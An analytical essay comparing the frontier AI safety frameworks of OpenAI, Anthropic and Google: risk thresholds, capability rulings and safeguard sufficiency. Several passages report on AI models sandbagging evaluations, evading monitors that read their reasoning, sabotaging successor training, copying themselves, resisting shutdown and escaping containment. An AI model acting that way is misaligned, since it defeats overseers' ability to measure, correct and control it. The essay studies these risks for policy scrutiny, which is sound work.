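In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic liked the structure of the framework's second version but was "moderately worried" about its thresholds, especially for cyberattack. Besides the risk of outside attacks, OpenAI warns that a model able to hack well and act alone for long periods could break out of the systems meant to contain it, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. For this reason, High cyber ability is the only High rating that requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company.

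Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, and Anthropic does not explain why in its policy. One possible reason is that it sets a very high bar for catastrophic risk, which few cyberattacks would meet. But a model that could disable hospitals or power grids in many countries at once might meet that bar, and OpenAI considers such a catastrophe possible.

Anthropic assesses cyber abilities under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. When it published the framework under California's frontier AI law, Anthropic said that it covers cyber offence and includes a tiered system for evaluating what its models can do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not state what level of cyber ability should trigger stronger protection across the industry. Anthropic's promises to delay a model in certain competitive situations depend on its threshold for automated AI research. A model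 with extraordinary hacking skills but limited research ability would not trigger them, though Anthropic could still choose to wait.

### Manipulation

Since dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI has relied on investigations of influence operations and on other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It justified the change by citing its definition of severe harm, but did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Persuasion may have failed the severity criterion, because the harm of a stolen election is difficult to express in deaths or dollars. Or it may have failed the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, because propaganda often works slowly and people can answer it.

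Google has a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, if severe harm could reasonably follow. It acknowledges that such harm would develop more slowly than other kinds and that society has defences against it. Google sees these as reasons to avoid costly security measures, but still keeps the threshold. The threshold is hard to apply from outside because Google doesn't name the high-stakes settings.

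OpenAI could have compromised by making persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own o3 model recommended at least that. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its legal compliance document, but it set no tiers for the risk and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation.

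### Misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The thresholds described so far concern people who misuse a model, but a misaligned model may cause harm itself, and whether it can depends partly on what people allow it to do.

Anthropic sets a "capability or usage threshold" for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model that is below the threshold as a chatbot could cross it if a company used it to write training code.

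Google's threshold depends only on a model's abilities. A model reaches the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its own circumstances and avoids basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

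OpenAI lists several related abilities as Research Categories, including acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. It considers the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-copying too immature for full tracking. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its protections would still work. But if a model can survive and spread on its own, OpenAI plans to make that ability a tracked category, which means writing the threshold after the ability has appeared.

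OpenAI has drafted graded thresholds for misalignment in its compliance document, but not in the framework that sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. The compliance document has three mostly exploratory tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model matches a human expert on long and complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control.

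### Automated AI research

A model good enough at AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. Capabilities might then improve too quickly for safeguards, and the people responsible for them, to keep up. Each company has one test for whether AI can do its researchers' jobs and another for whether AI progress has sped up.

The three companies' thresholds for AI that could replace researchers differ mainly in how much the AI can cost. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Google's automation level covers a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team. A model that could replace everyone at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. OpenAI's threshold is a "superhuman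 research-scientist agent" and has no cost limit.

OpenAI also has a lower step, High, which a model reaches if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had a similar step, a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later, and its current table has no such step. The misalignment threshold partly replaces it, since the old rule required Anthropic to show how it was limiting the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

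#### Measuring an acceleration

A model meets OpenAI's speed test for the Critical threshold if it brings about a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about twenty weeks in 2024.

Anthropic sets the bar at double the usual rate, meaning that AI makes as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. In the example that Anthropic gives, the computing power used for training triples in a year. Algorithms also become three times as efficient, so that a developer gets three times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these gains have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale:

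3 × 3 = 9

A second year at that pace multiplies the result by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. So AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic research to double the speed of overall progress.

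OpenAI doesn't measure progress this way, but the same figures show how much the two tests differ. Five years of progress in one year would be a 59,049-fold increase (9⁵). A sustained tripling of the pace of progress by AI would meet Anthropic's threshold, provided that research automation was plausibly the main cause. It would not meet OpenAI's one-fifth test, although the model might still count as Critical if it was a superhuman researcher.

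Google's acceleration level has no numerical threshold. It applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become "substantially" faster than its historical rate. A model therefore qualifies only after the acceleration has happened. OpenAI calls its own speed test a lagging indicator for the same reason. Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, so Anthropic could act earlier.

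#### Why Anthropic revised its threshold twice

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress in what AI can do or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in what AI can do.

The two readings can give different results for the same model. Suppose that AI makes researchers twice as productive, and that this doubles the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before. In a year, algorithms become nine times as efficient and computing power triples, for a total increase of 27-fold. That is a year and a half of normal progress, well short of two years. Under the productivity reading, the model would already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on its website that the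 April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but wrote in the policy's list of changes that this one involved "some substantive changes".

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI contributes a great deal to research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. For example, a chip shortage might cut the normal ninefold yearly increase to threefold, and AI tools might bring it back up to ninefold. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage.

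Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. The rate of progress must now be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen, without such help, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may well continue at the same pace. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

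The threshold also rises when computing power grows faster, so a company cannot cross it just by buying more chips. If a building boom allowed computing power to grow ninefold in a year while algorithms improved at their usual pace, the expected increase would be 27-fold. Progress would then have to reach 729-fold, or 27 times 27, to count as doubled.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for detecting a runaway acceleration, but its tests could miss a company's growing dependence on AI. AI could be doing most of the company's research, with staff understanding less and less of it, while progress stayed at its normal speed. Neither test would be met until AI could replace the whole research staff. If the chip shortage then ended, progress could speed up suddenly at a company that already depended on AI researchers. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds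 with lighter requirements, which would help to detect this dependence sooner.

### One model under three definitions

A hypothetical model can guide someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience through growing a known disease agent. It explains each step and works out what went wrong when one fails. It cannot design a new agent or run a laboratory by itself. Its developer has not yet added any safeguards.

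This model is High under OpenAI's framework because it gives a novice much more help with a known agent than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI can assign this rating without estimating how many people an attack would kill. The model is not Critical, because the agent isn't new and a human does the laboratory work. It could become Critical if OpenAI connected it to automated equipment and found that it could produce a regulated agent from start to finish without help.

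Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires that the model help people both make and use the weapon, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that guided someone through to the release of a deadly, contagious agent would meet it. If the model's help ended once the agent had been grown, or if the agent could not spread from person to person, Anthropic could argue that the model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons would not apply.

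Google would have to estimate how much harm the model adds. Suppose that, compared with a world without generative AI, the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That adds an average of nine deaths a year. Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could refer to the greater chance of a severe attack, which would put the model at the Critical level, or to the average, which probably would not. The first reading is more likely because Google elsewhere describes its Critical levels as points where a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". If the attack could kill dozens of people but not thousands, the model would probably reach only the Tracked level, and Google could release it without writing a safety case.

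## Deciding that a model has reached a threshold

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer has only test scores, the impressions of experts who have tried to misuse the model, and a threshold written in words such as "meaningful" or "significantly". It can't ethically test whether novices using the model would succeed in making a biological weapon, so it has to infer the answer from safer substitutes. The three companies use different procedures to do this, but all of them end in a judgement.

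### From test scores to a ruling

OpenAI begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests it can repeat for every new model its framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold. It can also rule that the model has reached it, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, a study in a real laboratory or tests by an outside evaluator.

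The preset scores inform the decision but don't settle it. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This is reasonable, since a badly designed test shouldn't trigger months of work. But it means an outsider who knew both a model's score and the indicative threshold still couldn't predict the decision.

OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests should also include retraining. It treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI gives biological tests priority and uses them to rate the whole chemical and biological category, so it could underrate a model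 that is unusually good at chemistry.

Google instead sets its alert thresholds below the Critical levels to leave a safety margin. If models improve so fast that this margin is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes one example, Google's cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google used hacking puzzles at undergraduate, graduate and professional level to test how well the model could attack alone. It then used eight challenges to test how much the model could help a human attacker with reconnaissance, building tools, using them and operational security, which includes avoiding detection. The model crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers, but Google decided that it had not reached the Critical level.

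After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans apply the framework's safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the Critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Some room to recalibrate makes sense because a test can turn out to be too easy, but it also lets the company that would have to act on an alert change the threshold that triggers it.

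Google repeats the full assessment when a later version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version's risk. For automated AI research, Google can also look at how much its models speed up its own work. It reasons that an attacker might put more effort into misusing a model than Google's testers did, but that an outside group is unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

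### Anthropic's move away from fixed tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy also relied on a buffer, but specified its size. The tests had to give warning early enough for a model that passed to remain safe at six times its current effective computing power, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips. Anthropic was to test a model whenever its effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months, so the next test should come before the model became dangerous.

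In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions and past observations instead. It also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Omitting those techniques was probably the more serious lapse, since it can make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

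Version 2.0, published that month, required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with improvements users might make after release. If it lacked the evidence to do so, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply more protection. Anthropic also extended the testing interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed and lower-quality work.

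Since February 2026, the main document has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. It covers the company's models together, including both their abilities and the measures that limit the risk. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under version 3. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its system card, Anthropic now puts less weight on deciding whether a model has reached a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must discuss how the model changes the previous Risk Report.

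Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Its confidence varies by claim, from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment and a section on limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

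A critic can dispute any one of these claims, which is harder to do with a statement that a model passed. But the format doesn't set a point at which the conclusion has to change. Under the 2024 rule, failing to make the case triggered stronger protections. When the argument is about overall risk, a developer can account for a bad result by changing the conclusion from "very low" to "low".

### "Has reached" and "cannot rule out"

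A developer that says a model has reached a threshold claims to have evidence of the ability, while one that says it cannot rule this out claims only that its evidence against the ability is too weak. The same test results can fail to show either that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests don't establish whether a model's risk is low or high, and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because a model that answers virology questions well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out. The results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available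 by the time such studies ended.

If a developer wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it may release the model without the protections it needs. It can add safeguards to an online service later, but it can't undo an attack or recover weights that someone has copied. If it wrongly decides that the model is above the threshold, it spends money on unnecessary security, and its filters may block legitimate questions from biologists.

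This comparison favors caution at the first serious thresholds, given the protections developers apply there. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. The comparison is much harder at OpenAI's Critical threshold, where a false alarm could halt work on the company's most valuable model. Companies therefore have the strongest commercial reason to wait for conclusive evidence at a threshold like this one, where waiting is also most dangerous.

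A precautionary decision that a model has reached a threshold is also less persuasive to outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A government is less likely to impose costs on a whole industry when one company cannot rule out a dangerous capability than when the company has demonstrated one.

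Under its framework, OpenAI will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to reach a threshold, even without a formal ruling. The framework has no general rule that OpenAI must treat a model as having reached a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. In practice, OpenAI has gone further than its framework and treated models as High when the evidence was inconclusive. Under Google's framework, a model reaches the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if Google cannot rule out the danger.

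### The precautionary rulings of 2025 and early 2026

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was Anthropic's first model to launch with ASL-3 protections. The Future of Life Institute counted more than ten biology evaluations in Anthropic's evidence, including expert red-teaming, virology questions with and without images, attempts to get around DNA order screening, and a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

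In that trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had ordinary internet resources, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The internet group scored 25 percent on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement. The margins were wide, at 13 percentage points either way for both groups. Taking the margins at their extremes gives a crude idea of the uncertainty:

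(63 − 13) ÷ (25 + 13) ≈ 1.3

(63 + 13) ÷ (25 − 13) ≈ 6.3

Opus 4 might have helped only a little, or improved the plans sixfold. The trial also measured written plans, and someone with a good plan would still have to produce a working weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out the level of help that called for ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic released the model with them. This was a sensible decision given the results, and it didn't depend on believing that the model could turn a novice into a bioterrorist.

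OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, which it had not done for any earlier model. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for that level.

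Google's first alert in the weapons domain came with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning before it answers (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025). A few months earlier, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a Critical level in any area. The Deep Think alert was a weaker finding than the other two because it meant only that the model might be close to the Critical level and needed closer assessment.

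Within about ten weeks, all three companies had thus become unsure whether their models had reached a biology threshold. This may reflect how similar their models had become. It may also reflect similar weaknesses in their tests. Once models do well on most written biology questions, all developers that rely on such questions lose their main evidence of safety at about the same time.

OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Again it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and by August 2026 it was unsure whether Astra reached the next threshold, Critical.

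### When the tests stop helping

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its old threshold for automating entry-level research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short of the threshold. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

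The people surveyed knew the work well and had presumably used the model far more than any outsider. But the sample was small, at 16 employees, and their company had a financial interest in the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, while still ruling that the model had not crossed it. The ruling, which Anthropic could no longer make with confidence, therefore mattered less in practice.

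Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold for new biological weapons has also come to depend on people. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence, found that most of the case depended on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. According to the review, the newest automated test for this threshold was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

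Human red-teaming can detect weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would miss, such as a plan that looks expert but would fail at the third step. But it is slow, expensive and hard to replicate for the next model. Panels may disagree about what counts as good strategic judgement, so a change in the result can come from the panel as well as from the model.

A more basic problem is that a model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra hides its ability by choice. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low ability than it was for earlier models.

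Under OpenAI's framework, if a model can and does sandbag, the company should either use a test method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. The upper bound is the safer choice, but it is hard to set for an ability the model isn't showing. It also leaves the company with a "cannot rule out" judgment again, since a cautious enough bound will put many capable models above the threshold.

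### How recent models were classified

The table compares recent decisions by the three companies. Anthropic and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so their columns describe earlier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A finding about what the model can do without safeguards therefore applies to both.

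| Area | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold for known weapons reached; threshold for new weapons not reached, "with some uncertainty" | High | Critical level not reached |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Critical | Alert threshold reached; Critical level not reached |
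| Automated AI research | Risk low | High | Critical level not reached |
| Misalignment | Risk low, previously very low | No threshold | Assessed before the current Tracked level existed |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Critical level not reached |

The Google column draws partly on *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than the other two models, so its lower ratings aren't evidence that Google applies a more lenient standard.

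OpenAI and Anthropic now agree fairly closely that their models are above the biology threshold for helping people who have basic training and below the one for the most dangerous new weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of biological evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds, along with tests the company ran only for information.

Some newer tests are meant to measure work that a quiz would miss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to predict whether an experiment would support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not have seen the answers. In another, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its work. The simulation is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers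 a model that can run the whole production process. But 21 results is a very small sample, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real equipment.

An independent test gives the High rating some support. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had access to a version without biological safeguards, so refusals shouldn't have hidden the model's abilities. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was enough time to run benchmarks but far too little for a laboratory trial with novices.

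Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also doubted that the model should be rated Critical in biology, though he wasn't confident. Scores on the High-level tests had slipped slightly, and he worried that the model might have recognised the tests or held back. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

For AI research, the two companies' labels differ less than they appear to, because Anthropic no longer has a lower threshold comparable to OpenAI's High. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at High that OpenAI has released to the public, while its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, is below that level. Mythos 5.1 could be as useful to researchers as Astra and still fall well short of Anthropic's remaining threshold.

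Anthropic's ruling is contested. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) titles its passage on the next model's automated-research risk "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic itself has raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low because of recent incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents provided evidence about the models' conduct that Anthropic's planned alignment tests had not.

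## Mitigating enough to proceed

Once a developer determines that a model has reached a threshold, it must decide how much protection is enough to proceed. Frameworks have set this standard in three ways.

Some frameworks set a risk limit, which is the highest residual risk they allow. OpenAI's 2023 framework required a model to score medium or below after mitigation, and Meta's current limit is "moderate or lower". Others set a standard, which is a set of protections specified in advance, and let the developer proceed once these are in place. Anthropic did this with its AI Safety Levels until February 2026. The third approach is a sufficiency judgement, in which the developer considers the model, the threat and the safeguards together and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

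A developer can meet a named standard and still release a dangerous model, because the standard specifies protections and doesn't limit the harm that could occur despite them. A risk limit covers that harm, but someone has to estimate how large it is. A sufficiency judgement requires neither a list of protections nor a precise estimate of harm, but it gives outsiders no definite criterion for checking the decision.

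Most developers combine these approaches, often with one rule for misuse and another for theft of the weights.

| Developer | Bar for deployment safeguards | Bar for security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Named ASL standard | Named ASL standard |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Company plans, then a judgement on whether benefits justify the remaining risk | The same |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | List of required practices |
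| Google, 2026 | Judgement that residual risk is at an "acceptable level" | Recommended level, or another that Google judges adequate |
| Meta, 2026 | Risk limit of moderate or lower | Controls set by the tier before mitigation |

Like a risk limit, Google's wording requires the risk to come down to a certain level. Google doesn't define that level, so in practice its staff must judge each case.

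Anthropic's named standards also left room for judgement. In October 2024, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", describing what the protections had to achieve instead of listing specific technical safeguards. For example, a model open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming, but someone still had to decide what counted as passing. For sufficiently trusted users, access controls and monitoring were enough.

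Companies can change the standards they write for themselves. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that its biological threat model involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft by a few employees. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had dropped the requirement because the threat didn't warrant it or because the company couldn't meet it.

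### How OpenAI decides that safeguards suffice

OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a particular release could lead to severe harm. For each one, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold", the result it has to achieve.

OpenAI puts the results in a Safeguards Report, a format it says parallels Anthropic's. The report matches each route to harm with the safeguards that cover it, describes how effective those safeguards are, assesses the residual risk and notes important limitations in the evidence.

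The safeguards must support at least one of several claims about each route. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. For a misaligned model, it can argue that:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself;
- it applies human values reliably, even in new situations;
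- it follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- human and AI overseers would detect and stop a harmful action;
- its permissions and connections don't allow it to do the damage.

One well-supported claim can be enough for each route to harm. This makes sense when the claim is strong, since a model with no access to the outside world doesn't also need perfect values to be safe. Relying on one claim is riskier when it is about the model's values or obedience, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

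The Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's capability level, the threat, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the risk that other companies' models already create. The list doesn't include the model's benefits. The group can recommend release if it is confident in the safeguards, or it can ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a different form of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

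Astra was the first Critical model to go through this process, and it was already in development when OpenAI had to work out what Critical safeguards should achieve. The company decided they had to prevent malicious users from using the model to attack well-protected systems, and detect and contain harmful actions Astra might take by itself. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, set stricter limits for high-risk accounts and added monitoring that can stop a task. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

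On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it believed these measures sufficiently minimized the risk, and it released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned overall, so the decision to release may have been right. But the framework doesn't specify how much weaker the monitoring can become before the safeguards no longer count as sufficient.

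### How Google reaches an "acceptable level"

When a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, the company repeatedly improves and tests the model's safeguards until it has an estimate of the residual risk for its governance function to review. The estimate can cover the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the strength of the safeguards, the chance that someone will circumvent or disable one, the scope of the release, what rival models offer, and improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment.

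Google needs stronger safeguards if past incidents show that people often try to misuse models of this kind, but weaker ones may be enough if such attempts are rare.

For misalignment and automated AI research, the corresponding list omits rival models and adds the model's own tendencies. Google can accept a model at its Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness without showing that its safeguards work, if it considers the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

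Google accepts the safeguards if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. It judges this by proportionality, the principle that safeguards should match the expected impact of the risk. But Google also uses the principle to balance safety against innovation, so the cost of a safeguard can affect how much risk is acceptable. If two models are equally dangerous, Google could accept more residual risk from one that is much more expensive to protect.

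Google weighs security against innovation in its recommendations. For a model that could automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends exceptional security even if this substantially hinders innovation, though it stresses that the whole field must adopt the same security. It recommends less security for models that could help with cyberattacks or manipulation, partly because more would hinder innovation.

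Even these recommendations aren't fixed requirements. Google can proceed below the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also proceed if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, even though a mistake is hardest to reverse once weights are public.

### Anthropic's two columns

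The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, which its current policy lists side by side, varies by threshold.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer | Does Anthropic expect to meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous | Yes, without a guarantee |
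| New chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument, extended to well-funded and well-staffed attackers | Not stated |
| Misalignment | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
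| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and jailbreak defences, and obtain outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves | Expects to lead the industry, but guarantees no level of safety |

The gap is widest for new weapons. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry would probably require security close to level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whose security standard does not cover some of the more capable attackers. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic could follow its plan in full and still fall well short of what it says the industry needs.

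Some of Anthropic's plans are specific enough to check. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is useful progress, but a company can be very good at finding jailbreaks and still not know how much risk remains from those it misses.

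#### Weighing the benefits

Anthropic makes its broader judgement in its Risk Reports. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after its protections. It also discusses whether a model has crossed a threshold in the table and, where relevant, whether Anthropic is meeting the industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic combines these findings into an overall assessment, then makes a risk-benefit determination, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic can therefore report that it hasn't met the industry-wide recommendation and still conclude that it should continue.

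The benefits can be very broad. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discusses the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer, including especially beneficial uses of AI, making risk-reducing practices practical and informing the world about AI. Most of these come from the company's position at the frontier and would count in favour of nearly any model that kept it there. They are also hard to compare with a small chance of catastrophe. The discussion of benefits takes up about four pages, and the section on the overall risk assessment and final determination takes up less than one.

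Anthropic came to the same conclusion in August, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. The company said its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test" but acknowledged that this could change as they became more capable. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of misalignment risk to low, and its policy doesn't specify how much further the estimate would have to rise before the benefits no longer justified the risk.

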